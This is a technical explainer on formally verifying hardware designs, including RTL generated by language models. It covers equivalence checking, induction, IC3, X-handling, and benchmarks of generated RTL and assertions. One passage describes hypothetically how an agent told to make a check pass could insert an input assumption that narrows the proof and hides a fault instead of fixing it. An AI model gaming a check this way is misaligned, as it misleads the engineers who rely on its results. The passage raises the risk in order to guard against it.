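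The random inputs only suggest which pairs to try. In the faulty design, the overflow signal agrees with the reference's on all but one in 131,072 inputs, so a few thousand simulations will probably suggest that the two are equal. The solver will refute this. The two signals differ on 65,536 inputs, one more than the outputs do, because both designs output 65,535 when $a$ is 65,535. A difference between internal signals is therefore not necessarily a fault, so the tool has to check whether it changes an output.

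Engineers can also choose the internal points themselves. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes this on graphics hardware at Intel. Once the tool has proved an intermediate point equal in both designs, it can use that fact when it checks the logic after it. The tool can go further and cut both circuits at that point, replacing the signal with a new free input. The logic after the cut is then much simpler to analyse, but the solver may try values that the real signal never takes and report a false difference.

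In *Formal that "Floats" High*, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025) checked a floating-point adder in two stages. Such an adder has to line up its two numbers before adding them, much as a person lines up decimal points. They proved the alignment stage first, then proved the addition and rounding on the assumption that the two designs' aligned numbers agree. Counterexamples in the first stage exposed two real faults, including one where the design picked the wrong operand as the larger when both had the same exponent. The second stage also produced mismatches because the proof allowed the two designs to have different exponents, so the engineers had to tighten its conditions. They later planted eight faults, such as a wrong shift and a broken rounding rule, and the checks caught all eight.

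### Why multipliers remain hard

Merging internal signals works well for adders because bit 5 of a running sum means the same thing in almost any design. It works less well for multipliers. A 16-bit multiplier forms 256 one-bit products and can add them in many different orders. Two fast multipliers may group these products so differently that they have hardly any internal signals in common between the first products and the final answer. The solver then has to connect the products to the answer directly, bit by bit. Even proving that $a \times b$ equals $b \times a$, which takes one line of algebra, has long been a difficult benchmark for SAT solvers.

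Older checkers relied on binary decision diagrams, graphs that represent a function by testing one input bit after another. With a fixed order of tests, two equivalent circuits give the same reduced graph, so the tool can just compare the graphs. For multipliers, the graph grows exponentially with the word length for any order of tests. Feng and Abraham report that most tools combine these diagrams with SAT, and advise engineers to use specialised methods on multipliers when a run aborts.

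One such method puts the algebra back. It treats each bit as a whole number that is either 0 or 1, and each gate as a polynomial. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a half adder, the small circuit that adds two bits $x$ and $y$. Its carry bit is $k = xy$ and its sum bit is $u = x + y - 2xy$. The carry counts double, so the value of the output is

$$u + 2k = (x + y - 2xy) + 2xy = x + y.$$

The $xy$ terms cancel. In a large multiplier, the checker makes such substitutions throughout the circuit and tests whether the difference between the two designs reduces to zero. This works best when the adders inside the netlist are still recognisable. If synthesis has rearranged them, the terms may not cancel soon enough, and the polynomial can become enormous. Tang and colleagues normally stopped at 100,000 terms but allowed a million for one circuit.

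RTLREX starts with a netlist whose RTL is missing. A language-model agent works out what the gates compute and writes readable RTL, which other programs must prove equivalent to the netlist. On 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, a direct check proved 15 of the results. Algebraic methods proved six more, and the remaining nine required combinations of smaller proofs.

To build such a combination, the agent proposes an internal signal $T$ in the netlist that seems to compute an expression $B$ in the RTL, such as one of the products. The checkers first prove that $T$ and $B$ are equal for every input. They then replace both with a free input $t$ and prove that the rest of the netlist and the rest of the RTL agree for every value of $t$. If both proofs succeed, the complete designs agree. The proofs have to cover every output bit and, if they treat operating modes separately, every mode.

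In one case, the netlist had 91,584 gates and 830 input bits, and the RTL was a sum of 13 products. The agent built an intermediate circuit by copying most of the netlist and rewriting the final summation in a more regular form. An ordinary check could prove this circuit equivalent to the netlist, since the two were nearly the same, and the algebraic method could prove it equivalent to the RTL.

The language model suggests where to divide the problem, but a checker must prove each suggested equality before any other proof can use it, so a bad suggestion wastes time without producing a false pass. The standard procedure, with fixed time limits, settled 18 of the 30 cases, and the other 12 required extra proof procedures with their own limits. A company that automatically checks thousands of generated blocks should expect inconclusive results for some arithmetic blocks.

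### When the registers do not correspond

The discussion so far has assumed that the two designs have matching registers. Suppose the language model also moves the addition ahead of the input registers to balance the work done in each clock period. The reference stores $a$, $b$ and $c$ in 33 register bits, then adds and limits the sum during the next period. The new design adds first, stores the 17-bit sum, and limits it during the next period. Both designs produce the same output at the same clock tick, but the reference's 33 register bits have no counterparts among the new design's 17. KiranKumar and colleagues say that a combinational checker fails on changes like this one, which engineers routinely make to fix timing and which often introduce bugs.

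Sequential equivalence checking handles such cases by comparing behaviour over time. In principle, the tool runs both designs side by side on the same inputs and treats them as a single machine, called the product machine. A state of this machine consists of the values of all registers in both designs. The designs are equivalent if their outputs agree in every state that the product machine can reach from reset. The two adders, including their output registers, have 82 register bits in total. These bits have $2^{82}$ combinations of values, but the machine can reach only a tiny fraction of them. After reset, for example, the 17-bit register always holds the sum of the other three.

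Tools rarely list the reachable states one by one. Many use induction over clock ticks, which takes two proofs for some chosen number $k$:

- Starting from reset, the outputs agree for the first $k$ ticks.
- Starting from any state at all, if the outputs agree for $k$ ticks in a row, they also agree at the next one.

Together these show that the outputs agree at every tick. Each covers a fixed number of ticks, so the tool can copy the circuit once per tick and give the combined circuit to a SAT solver.

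With $k = 1$, the second proof fails for the adders. The solver can pick a state in which the outputs agree now, the 17-bit register holds 5, and the reference's input registers all hold 0. At the next tick the outputs are 5 and 0. The machine can't reach this state from reset, but the second proof allows any starting state. Setting $k = 2$ fixes this, because after one tick both designs have loaded their registers from the same inputs.

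In circuits with feedback, there may be no $k$ large enough, because a counter can hold an unreachable value for as long as it is idle. The tool or the engineer then has to find and prove an additional fact about the reachable states. For the adders, adding the fact that the 17-bit register equals the sum of the other three would make even $k = 1$ sufficient.

Two designs may also take different numbers of clock ticks. If the language model adds a register stage and the answer arrives one tick later, a tick-by-tick comparison reports a difference. KiranKumar and colleagues tell the tool each design's delay so that it compares the right pairs of outputs. Whether an extra tick is acceptable depends on the blocks around the adder, so the specification has to state the allowed delay.

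### Checking the RTL and then the netlist

Engineers check the language model's work by comparing the generated RTL with a reference. After synthesis, they routinely check the netlist too, using the accepted RTL as the reference. This second check is usually easier because synthesis keeps most registers, while a language model writing from a specification may choose quite different registers from those in the reference.

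Both checks are needed. The faulty adder passes a check of the netlist alone because its gates reproduce the carry fault exactly, and a check of the RTL alone misses mistakes made by the synthesis program or in a late manual change to the gates. When both checks pass under compatible conditions, the netlist behaves like the reference. A tool could in principle compare the netlist with the reference directly, but it would have to handle the language model's and the synthesis program's changes at once. The circuit with 91,584 gates shows how much an intermediate version can help.

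Netlists also contain parts that the RTL lacks. Synthesis may add scan chains, which connect registers in series so that test equipment can load and read them after manufacture. It may also add clock gating, which stops the clock to idle registers to save power. Feng and Abraham explain that engineers switch scan off for the comparison, which leaves the scan logic unchecked, and they recommend testing that logic separately by simulating the netlist.

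Equivalence checking can also save time when a design changes often. At Intel, proving arithmetic operations from scratch took three to five days. Engineers instead compared each new version with one they had already proved, which took less than an hour on one machine. KiranKumar and colleagues also report many cases in which equivalence checking found a corner case that a change's simulation tests had missed. They give no rate, and they add that longer weekly simulations would have found some of these.

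### Designs that pass their tests without a proof of equivalence

Generated RTL can pass a testbench and still differ from its reference. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) defines a metric for this, the share of passing designs that are wrong. Alvanaki and colleagues varied only the model that wrote the tests and found that this share depends heavily on the testbench. They used a benchmark's own test suite as the final check, so their figures don't count faults that only a proof would reveal.

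*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that manufactures many people's small circuits together. In each of its 1,114 tasks, one module is removed from a design and a model must write a replacement from the surrounding code. Yosys then compares the new module with the original, using a miter, a SAT solver and induction with $k = 30$. The paper describes these proofs as bounded at this depth, so they could miss a difference that appears only after a longer start-up sequence.

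In an initial trial of three models with the projects' own testbenches, code that compiled passed 95% to 97% of the time. In the equivalence check, the best of 11 models, Qwen3-Coder, wrote code that compiled on 86.8% of the tasks but was equivalent to the original on only 23.4%, or 27% of the designs that compiled. If its designs passed the testbenches as often as those of the three models, at least seven in ten of the designs that passed had no proof of equivalence.

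This result reflects the quality of the testbenches more than the limits of simulation in general. The median testbench exercised 67% of the code and contained a single check of a result. Only about a quarter had more than one check and covered at least 80% of the code. Some of the designs without a proof of equivalence may also be acceptable. The models had no specification, so they had to guess behaviour that the surrounding code might not determine. A rewritten module may also differ from the original only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends.

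The tool itself can also cause a missing proof. Before testing any model, Ghorab and colleagues compared each of 3,062 original modules with itself and kept only the 1,114 that passed. KiranKumar and colleagues describe one way a design can fail to match itself. If reset leaves a register unset, the tool may give the two copies different starting values. Engineers at Intel use self-comparison to find such registers. Comparing the reference with itself is a useful and easy first step in an equivalence check, because the language model's code can't have caused a failure there.

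NotSoTiny also gives partial credit. Yosys divides each design into pieces of logic, called partitions, and the benchmark reports

$$\text{partition coverage} = \frac{\text{partitions proved equivalent}}{\text{all partitions}} \times 100\%.$$

Qwen3-Coder averaged 66.8% partition coverage, so many of its failed modules were partly right. However, partition coverage measures how much of the logic is correct, not how often the outputs are. If each output bit of the adder were one partition, the carry fault would reduce the score to 0% because it can corrupt any of the 16 bits, yet the adder is right on more than 99.999% of inputs. A design with only its lowest output bit inverted would score 94% and be wrong on every input. Partition coverage can help compare models or locate a fault, but it doesn't show how close a design is to being usable.

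Other benchmarks have replaced testbenches with proofs. Zheng and colleagues describe FormalEval, a 2025 method by Jiang, Wang and colleagues that checks generated RTL for sequential equivalence with a reference and returns a proof or a counterexample. Zheng and colleagues contrast it with DeepRTL2, a learned model that predicts whether two designs are equivalent and was right 68.1% of the time. That accuracy may be useful for sorting candidates but is far too low for accepting them.

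*RTL-BenchLS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies equivalence checking to 10,028 designs, each of which first passed a comparison with itself. In one task, a model summarises a design and then rebuilds it from the summary. In another, it fills in a missing part. The best scores among eight models were about 23% on the first task and 28% on the second, compared with nearly 88% for leading models on VerilogEval, which uses simulation. The tasks differ and many of the *RTL-BenchLS* designs are much larger, so the gap doesn't measure how many faults simulation misses.

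The third task uses 108 real bug reports from open-source projects. A model's repair counts as correct only if it is equivalent to the developer's, and the best model succeeded on about 12%. This rule is strict because a bug report seldom specifies what the circuit should do in every case. If a model's repair fixes the reported bug but handles an input the report doesn't mention in a different, equally reasonable way, the checker correctly finds that the two repairs differ, and the benchmark counts a failure.

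## What an equivalence pass leaves unproved

Accepting a faulty design can mean paying for a new set of masks, whereas rejecting a reasonable repair only takes some of an engineer's time. Feng and Abraham warn that equivalence checkers have passed non-equivalent designs in real projects, and that this can result from misuse of the tool as well as from a bug in it. If the mistake is in the settings, the proof is valid but covers less than the engineer thinks. So an engineer who reads "equivalent" at the end of a run also needs to know what the tool assumed, skipped or left open.

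### Assumptions about the inputs

The faulty adder fails only when $b$ is 65,535 and the carry-in $c$ is 1. Suppose someone tells the checker to assume that $c$ is always 0. The solver then looks for an input that makes $M \land \lnot c$ true, where $M$ is the miter's output, and finds none, because comparing the 16-bit sum with $a$ catches every overflow when there is no carry-in. The tool reports that the two adders are equivalent. This is correct for the $2^{32}$ combinations it considered, but all 65,535 failing combinations have $c = 1$.

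The assumption may be justified. If the chip has one copy of the adder and its carry-in is always 0, the fault can never show. Feng and Abraham explain that RTL is often more general than a particular chip needs, and that synthesis deletes the logic for cases that a constraint rules out. Without the same constraint, the checker would report differences that can't occur. But if another engineer later uses the adder as the upper half of a 32-bit adder and connects the carry from the lower half to $c$, the old proof doesn't cover that use.

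Assumptions can also contradict each other. Feng and Abraham give an example in which one constraint makes two signals opposites and another implies that they are equal. No input can satisfy both constraints, so any design passes, which is called a vacuous proof.

The reviewer should find every assumption in the tool's list of constraints, including any from a separate control file. A simple test is to remove each assumption in turn and rerun the check. If the check still passes, it didn't need the assumption. If it fails, the counterexample shows a case that the assumption excluded, such as $b = 65{,}535$ with $c = 1$, and somebody has to explain why that case can't occur. To detect assumptions that contradict each other, the engineer can use the solver to look for an input that satisfies all of them.

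This practice was reasonably safe when the person who wrote the constraint knew the neighbouring block and had to answer for it. An agent told to make the check pass can succeed by repairing the carry logic or by assuming that $c$ is 0, and the final verdict looks the same. The assumption may even be in the RTL. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking*, the manual for the relevant Yosys commands, describes an option that applies every assumption written into the design. With that option on, a generator that can edit only the RTL could still narrow the proof. This risk follows from how the option works, not from a recorded incident, but searching generated code for assumptions before the run is an easy way to guard against it.

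### Modules and signals that the tool skips

Engineers often tell a checker to treat a module as a black box and ignore its contents. Feng and Abraham list analogue circuits, blocks bought from other companies, large memories and multipliers as examples. The tool still proves that both designs send the same signals into the box, and it checks the logic that receives the box's outputs. If the adder's arithmetic is in its own module and the engineer makes that module a black box in both designs, the check covers only the registers and wires around it and misses the carry fault.

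Both designs normally contain the same purchased block or memory, so the comparison loses nothing by treating it as a black box. But a language model that rewrites a whole file may keep a module's name and connections while changing its contents, and the comparison would miss that change. Before accepting a black box, the engineer should confirm that its code is identical in both designs or check it separately. Feng and Abraham recommend separate checks for large designs anyway, with each block checked on its own and the top level checked with those blocks as black boxes.

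The tool's report should list every black box. Some may be accidental, since engineers can set tools to black-box any module whose code is missing. Yosys has a related option to ignore components it has no logical model for, and people may turn it on just to get past an error message.

An equivalence check can also leave out signals. For the version of the adder with matching registers, the tool should match 49 register bits (33 for the inputs and 16 for the output) and all 16 output bits, with nothing left over. If the model adds an output that shows the last value of $a$, perhaps for debugging, the reference has no matching output. A tool that compares only the shared outputs can correctly prove that $s$ is the same in both designs while leaving the added output unchecked.

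Engineers are used to seeing leftover registers when they compare RTL with a netlist, because synthesis adds some and deletes others. Even there, Feng and Abraham advise caution about ignoring a register that can't affect any output, because a later step may connect it to a scan chain. Ignoring leftovers is even less safe with generated RTL, where an extra register or output is new behaviour that the model wrote. Mistakes in the list of inputs and outputs also happen without language models. Feng and Abraham mention a real design in which someone had declared an input as an output, and an engineer noticed the mistake only in a late inspection.

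Yosys also lets the user prove only selected comparison points, or give it a file of names it should not match. Leaving out an internal wire is harmless if the outputs that depend on it still have to match, but leaving out an output removes it from the proof. The command that prints the final status reports an error for unproven points only if the user adds the "-assert" option. A script that relies on that error but omits the option will continue as if the check had passed.

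### Unknown and don't-care values

Besides 0 and 1, a Verilog signal can have the value X. A settled wire on a real chip is 0 or 1, so X exists only in the tools. Simulators treat X as an unknown value, while synthesis tools treat an X that the designer assigns as "don't care" and may replace it with 0 or 1, whichever gives smaller logic. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003) collects the resulting problems at the processor company ARM, including several in which an equivalence checker passed pairs of designs that behaved differently.

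Suppose a language model writes an adder that outputs the correct sum when there is no overflow and X when there is. Synthesis would probably turn this into an adder that wraps around, because outputting the lowest 16 bits of the sum takes no extra gates. Whether the checker accepts the RTL depends on how it treats X. The table shows the result under each setting when one of the two adders outputs X on overflow and the other correctly outputs 65,535. The names of the last two settings are Turpin's.

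| Setting | How the checker treats X | X in the generated design | X in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't-care on both sides | X matches anything | Pass | Pass |
| Consistency | X in the reference matches anything; an X in the generated design must match whether it becomes 0 or 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Equality | Every X must match whether it becomes 0 or 1 | Fail | Fail |

Turpin found in 2003 that a widely used checker, Verplex Conformal, treated X as a don't-care in both designs by default. ARM noticed this when it compared a Verilog design with its VHDL translation. Turpin expected the next version to address this, so the default may well have changed, but the reviewer should still check which setting the run used.

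Whether two designs count as consistent depends on which one is the reference. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* describes this for EQY, the checker that Chang and colleagues used to test specifications. EQY lets an X in the reference's output match anything, but it requires every possible output of the other design to be one the reference allows. If a script swaps the two files, the language model's adder becomes the reference and its X on overflow passes. The later netlist check deliberately uses the accepted RTL as the reference, so an X in the RTL's output also matches anything. This is safe only if the earlier check tried both values for each X.

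Simulation can also mislead, because a Verilog "if" statement treats an X condition as false. In one of Turpin's examples, there are two inputs, $i$ and $j$. An intermediate signal $p$ equals $j$ when $i$ is 1 and is X when $i$ is 0. The output $q$ is 0 if $p$ is 1, and equals $j$ otherwise. When $i$ is 0 and $j$ is 1, $p$ is X, so the simulator takes the "else" branch and sets $q$ to 1. But the simplest circuit makes $p$ always equal to $j$, so $q$ is always 0. A test that $q$ can reach 1 therefore passes on the RTL and fails on the chip. A consistency check still passes because the netlist is a legitimate choice for the don't-cares, but the equality setting reveals the difference.

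Some mismatches of this kind don't matter. DeepChip's *ESNUG 495 Item 6* (2011) gives the example of a signal defined as "$a$ and not $a$". A simulator outputs X when $a$ is X, while synthesis correctly replaces the signal with a constant 0. Equivalence checkers don't report the difference because the original logic and the constant agree whenever $a$ is 0 or 1. Tang and colleagues likewise define equivalence only over inputs of 0 and 1.

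Comments can cause a similar mismatch when they contain instructions to the synthesis program. At ARM, one such instruction made the program assume that only one of four selection signals would be on at a time. When two were on, the RTL simulation used the first match and gave a bus signal the value 2. The synthesized logic merged two values and gave 3, which the bus rules forbid. Equivalence checkers can follow the same instruction and so miss the fault. Formal verification of the bus rule exposed the fault before the design shipped.

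A human designer who writes X usually has a reason, for example that the block upstream never sends numbers large enough to overflow. The reason may be wrong, but a reviewer can ask about it. A language model may write the same line only because similar lines are common in its training data. This worry is plausible, but the documented habits of models are mixed. *Mitigating hallucinations and omissions in LLMs for invertible problems* (2025) reports that models added default branches to handle X in case statements that already covered every combination of 0s and 1s, which did no harm. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows*, by Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues (2026), models instead left the default branch out of traffic-light controllers. The controllers passed simulation because the tests never entered an unused state, but then failed in synthesis. The models in this second study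 were small open ones with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the generators that chip companies use in late 2026.

No equivalence setting reliably catches a missing default branch in a case statement. If the tested signal is X, no branch matches and the simulated output keeps its old value, but the synthesized gates don't store that value. Companies handle this with coding rules, which a program called a linter can enforce. The *Verilog Coding Style Guide* of Open Secura, an open-source hardware project from Google, requires a default branch even when the others cover every case. It also bans the two synthesis instructions involved in ARM's fault, and "casex", a form of case statement in which an unexpected X can match the wrong branch. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) treats similar rules, such as assigning every output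 in every branch, as part of what generated code must satisfy. These rules also work well for code written by language models, because a linter checks the code without relying on anything its author knew.

The advice on don't-cares is less settled. Open Secura's guide encourages designers to use them wherever it is safe because they help synthesis produce better logic. Turpin thinks the risk of hiding a bug outweighs the gain unless someone proves that the design never reaches the X, and recommends starting every comparison in the equality setting. If the equality check fails but the consistency check passes, the engineer should accept the design only after proving that the remaining X's are unreachable. This takes more work and produces false alarms, but it seems the better policy for generated code, where nobody may be able to explain why a case is safe to ignore.

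Simulators can also help. Tech Design Forums' *X propagation* describes a mode in Synopsys's VCS that tries both 0 and 1 for each X and merges the results. Engineers could also simulate the netlist, where this kind of false confidence is rare. However, *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs* says that repeating all of a large chip's tests this way is prohibitively expensive.

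### Reset and the number of clock ticks

A register without a reset can hold any value when the chip powers up. A combinational check doesn't cover this, because it assumes that matching registers in the two designs start with equal values. This hardly matters for the adder, because its registers' power-up values are gone after two clock ticks, and from then on $s$ depends only on inputs the surrounding circuit has sent.

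Under EQY's rules, a register in the reference that has no starting value begins as X (unknown), and an X in the reference matches any value in the generated design. X plus one is still X, so if the reference is a counter with no reset and no starting value, its output stays X forever, and a generated design that always outputs 7 would pass. YosysHQ suggests simulating a reset sequence first and using the resulting state as the starting point, which works if the circuit has a reset.

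A proof by induction can also leave open whether two circuits' outputs ever agree. The Yosys command "equiv_induct" proves that the circuits will not diverge once their outputs have agreed for $N$ ticks in a row, which YosysHQ calls a "weak definition" of equivalence. For example, two counters without a reset input, one starting at 0 and the other at 1, meet this definition because they would stay equal if they ever agreed, but their outputs differ at every tick. To check for initial agreement, YosysHQ recommends simulating the first $N$ ticks after reset. A bounded check from reset would be more thorough because it covers all inputs during those ticks.

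Ghorab and colleagues used this command with $N = 30$ for the NotSoTiny results, and they describe it as also proving that the outputs agree from reset. By YosysHQ's description, the command alone doesn't prove that. The results therefore still need evidence that the outputs agree for the first 30 ticks after reset. If they do, a successful induction proves that they agree at every later tick.

A bounded check has the opposite weakness, because it starts from reset and stops after a fixed number of ticks. The counter in Chang and colleagues' example runs from 0 to 999. If a model's version returned to 0 after 998, a check of the first 10 ticks would find no difference. At one gigahertz, a million ticks cover only a millisecond of operation. A reviewer who sees "depth 10" in a report therefore needs to know whether 10 was the depth used for induction or the number of ticks after which the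 tool stopped. If the tool stopped there, the result is "no difference found within 10 ticks", and a script should not shorten this to "equivalent".

Human teams avoid many reset mistakes by copying a standard piece of code for every register. Language models can follow such a template too, but someone has to supply it and check that they followed it. Chakravertty and colleagues name missing resets as one of the main causes of failure in their models' designs with registers, and used templates to address it. Simulation can't be relied on to catch reset mistakes. *Practical Approach* shows that the way simulators treat X can make an asynchronous reset appear to work, and its slides list registers without a reset among the sources of X that can hide bugs. A linter can flag such registers whoever wrote them.

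### Properties that the comparison leaves out

Even when every setting is right, an equivalence check compares only what the two designs output at each clock tick. It assumes that the logic settles in time, which timing analysis must establish, and it doesn't measure power. Two equivalent adders can use quite different amounts of energy if one keeps switching its internal wires when its result isn't needed. If a language model rewrites a circuit to save power, the check can confirm that the function is unchanged, but not that the new circuit uses less power.

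Security adds a harder problem, because an attacker may learn a secret from how a chip behaves while it computes the right answer. Designers of encryption hardware sometimes combine a secret bit $k$ with a random bit $r$, so that the wires carry $k \oplus r$ and the chip's power use reveals less about $k$. Later logic removes the random bit:

$$(k \oplus r) \oplus r = k.$$

The random bit $r$ does not affect the outputs. A language model asked to make the circuit smaller could delete it, and an equivalence checker would correctly prove the new version equal to the old one. An engineer who knows why $r$ is there will keep it, but a language model may not know unless the specification gives the reason. The circuit can therefore lose a defence and still pass the equivalence check.

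A circuit's timing can also leak secrets. A multiplier might finish early when one of its inputs is 0. A cycle-by-cycle comparison with a multiplier that always takes eight clock cycles would find the difference. But if the engineer sets the tool to compare only the results once each design signals that it is done, the check passes, even though an attacker who measures the delay can tell when an input is 0.

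The check also treats every signal as a clean 0 or 1. On a real chip, neighbouring wires disturb each other, the supply voltage dips when many gates switch at once, and a register can hover between 0 and 1 if its input changes just as the clock ticks. A manufacturing defect can also break a wire on one chip but not on the next. Human-designed chips have the same problems, and engineers use separate analyses and factory tests to find them. The check doesn't cover power, secrecy or physical behaviour because of what it compares, and this isn't evidence that generated designs fail in these ways more often.

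The reference design may also contain unwanted behavior. If it has a forgotten debug command that outputs an encryption key, a faithful rewrite will keep that command, and a rewrite that removes it will fail the equivalence check. If the generator adds a hidden command that changes a compared output, a complete check will find it, even if the command responds to only one input in $2^{64}$. To find out whether the key can reach an output in either version, an engineer has to write a rule forbidding it and check the design against that rule.

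## Proving properties when there is no trusted design

Model checking works for a new block that has no trusted version, because it checks the design against stated rules, such as one that forbids an encryption key from reaching an output. Somebody has to write those rules, and engineers have begun to ask language models to write them too.

### States, transitions and two assertions

A model checker first turns the design into a transition system. The state $X$ consists of the values of all registers, and $Y$ stands for the inputs. The formula $\mathit{Init}(X)$ is true for the states the design can be in just after reset. The formula $T(X, Y, X')$ is true when the inputs $Y$ take the design from state $X$ to state $X'$ at the next clock tick. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from reset.

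A safety property $P(X)$ requires that something bad never happens, so it must be true in every reachable state. "Every request gets an answer within four ticks" is a safety property, because a short run can violate it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, which no finite run can refute because the answer might still come.

In the saturating adder, call the input registers $A$, $B$ and $C$ and the output register $S$. $S$ holds the result for the values that the input registers had one tick earlier, so the tool adds registers $A_p$, $B_p$ and $C_p$ to remember them. An engineer might then write a floor assertion, which says that the output is never smaller than $a$:

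$$S \ge A_p.$$

An overflow assertion says that the output is 65,535 whenever the true sum is larger than that:

$$A_p + B_p + C_p > 65{,}535 \;\Rightarrow\; S = 65{,}535.$$

The faulty adder that detects overflow by checking whether the 16-bit sum is smaller than $a$ satisfies the floor assertion, because its output is always either 65,535 or a sum that is at least $a$. It breaks the overflow assertion when $a$ is 0, $b$ is 65,535 and $c$ is 1. Whether the model checker finds this fault therefore depends on which assertion it is given. A circuit that always outputs 65,535 satisfies both assertions, so the engineer also has to check whether the set of properties is complete enough.

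### Bounded checking, induction and IC3

Bounded model checking copies the circuit once per tick and asks a SAT solver for a run of at most $k$ ticks that breaks the property:

$$\mathit{Init}(X_0) \land T(X_0,Y_0,X_1) \land \dots \land T(X_{k-1},Y_{k-1},X_k) \land (\lnot P(X_0) \lor \dots \lor \lnot P(X_k)).$$

With $k = 2$, the solver finds the carry fault, since one tick loads the inputs and the next produces the wrong output. If no failing run exists, the property holds for the first $k$ ticks. For the adder, two ticks are enough for a full proof because its registers depend only on the inputs of the last two ticks. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIll* that bounded checking is very good at finding bugs but can't prove a design correct when nobody knows how many ticks it needs to reach its most distant state. For designs with feedback, that number is usually unknown.

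Induction can cover all ticks, as it does in sequential equivalence checking. For a property $P$ and $k = 1$, the two proofs are:

$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow P, \qquad P \land T \Rightarrow P'.$$

Here $P'$ is the property applied to the next state. After the carry fault is fixed, both adder assertions pass this way, because the new value of $S$ depends only on $A$, $B$ and $C$.

Induction can fail to prove a true property. For example, a three-bit counter starts at 0, counts to 4 and returns to 0, and a "hold" input can stop it at any value. The counter never reaches 7, but the second proof of this property fails because the solver can start from 6, which satisfies the property and leads to 7. Such a state is called a counterexample to induction. It isn't a bug, since the counter never reaches 6. A larger $k$ (the general method is called $k$-induction) doesn't help, because the solver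 can hold the counter at 6 before moving to 7. Tools can forbid repeated states in the run, but a large design may then need an enormous $k$.

What the proof lacks is the fact that the counter never exceeds 4. IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), looks for such facts automatically. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-IC3*, describe it as building a series of frames $F_0, F_1, F_2, \dots$, where $F_i$ includes every state the design can reach within $i$ ticks and usually some that it can't. The tool shrinks the frames by adding lemmas, which are facts that hold for that many ticks. On the counter, a run can go as follows:

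1. $F_0$ contains only 0, and $F_1$ starts with all eight values, including the forbidden 7. The solver shows that 0 can't lead to 7 in one tick. The tool could now exclude 7 alone, but it tries to exclude more at once by ignoring some of the bits. It finds that "the counter is below 4" also holds after one tick.
2. $F_2$ also starts with all eight values. No value below 4 leads to 7, so the tool can exclude 7 again. It can't reuse "below 4", because 3 leads to 4. The best it finds is "neither 6 nor 7".
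3. In $F_3$ the value 7 turns up once more. $F_2$ still contains 5, which leads to 6, so the tool can't simply repeat the last lemma. It finds "neither 5 nor 7" instead and adds this to the earlier frames too. $F_2$ now contains only 0 to 4, which means that "neither 6 nor 7" also holds in $F_3$.

$F_2$ and $F_3$ are now the same set, so no tick leads out of it. The tool has found an inductive invariant, a formula $\mathit{Inv}$ with three properties:

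$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \land T \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow P.$$

This proves the property for every clock tick. When a frame contains a state that leads to a violation, IC3 searches backwards through that state's predecessors. If the search reaches a reset state, the path from there to the violation is a real counterexample.

### Why some runs never finish

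The number of possible states doubles with each added register bit, which is known as state explosion. IC3 avoids listing the states, but it may need so many lemmas that it runs out of time.

Su and colleagues show this with a small pipeline that adds three numbers in two different orders. Registers $r_1$ and $r_2$ hold $a+b$ and $c$, while $r_3$ and $r_4$ hold $a+c$ and $b$. At the next tick the circuit adds each pair, and the assertion says that the two results are equal. The proof needs one fact:

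$$r_1 + r_2 = r_3 + r_4.$$

Ordinary IC3 has to express this as clauses about single bits. The lowest bit alone takes eight clauses, and the total grows exponentially with the width of the numbers because each bit depends on the carries from all the bits below it. Induction with $k = 2$ proves the same assertion easily, because after one tick from any state the four registers hold a fresh set of inputs. Checkers therefore often run several methods side by side. The 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition still had 46 cases that no entrant solved.

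### Assertions written by language models

*FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether language models can write assertions. Its NL2SVA-Human part has 79 assertions that experts wrote for common blocks such as queues and arbiters. The model writes an assertion from an English description and the surrounding code, and Cadence's Jasper then checks whether it is logically equivalent to the expert's. GPT-4o did best. Its syntax was valid in 91.1% of cases, but only 45.6% of its assertions meant exactly the same as the expert's.

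In one near miss, the description said that data written to a queue must eventually come out. GPT-4o left out the keyword that makes this a requirement, and under SystemVerilog's rules its version can never fail, because the data might still come out later. In another, the description said that an arbiter must never be in more than one of three conditions at once. GPT-4o ruled out only the case where all three hold, so a design that was both busy and on hold would pass.

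Scores have risen since. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.8% for GPT-5 on the same 79 tasks and 75.8% for CodeV-SVA-14B, a smaller model trained for this job. The paper's own model, half the size of CodeV-SVA-14B, scores higher than both. Part of the rise comes from different test conditions, since GPT-4o itself gets 64.1% in this comparison. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better than any of these. With ten attempts, GPT-5 gets at least one right on 92.7% of the tasks, but an engineer with a new block has no reference assertion to show which attempt is right.

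Timing remains a weak spot. Of the 79 reference assertions, 62 involve no timing and six involve a bounded delay or an "if this, then that" rule. CodeV-SVA-14B wrote 46 assertions with such a delay or rule. Zou and colleagues call this template collapse, meaning that the model falls back on a few familiar patterns. Two assertions can look different and still be equivalent, so these counts don't directly measure errors. But changing a few characters can change an assertion's meaning from "acknowledge in the same tick" to "acknowledge one to three ticks later."

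If an assertion is too strict, a correct design fails and somebody looks at the counterexample, but if it is too loose, a faulty design passes and nobody has a reason to look. Zou and colleagues' checker distinguishes these errors by comparing the assertion with a reference, assuming each in turn and trying to prove the other. *SpecAlign* (Imperial and Zheng, 2026) doesn't need a reference. It classifies whether the specification supports each assertion and uses the result to improve the assertions that don't fit. This can find many mismatches, but it is a judgement about English text and doesn't prove anything.

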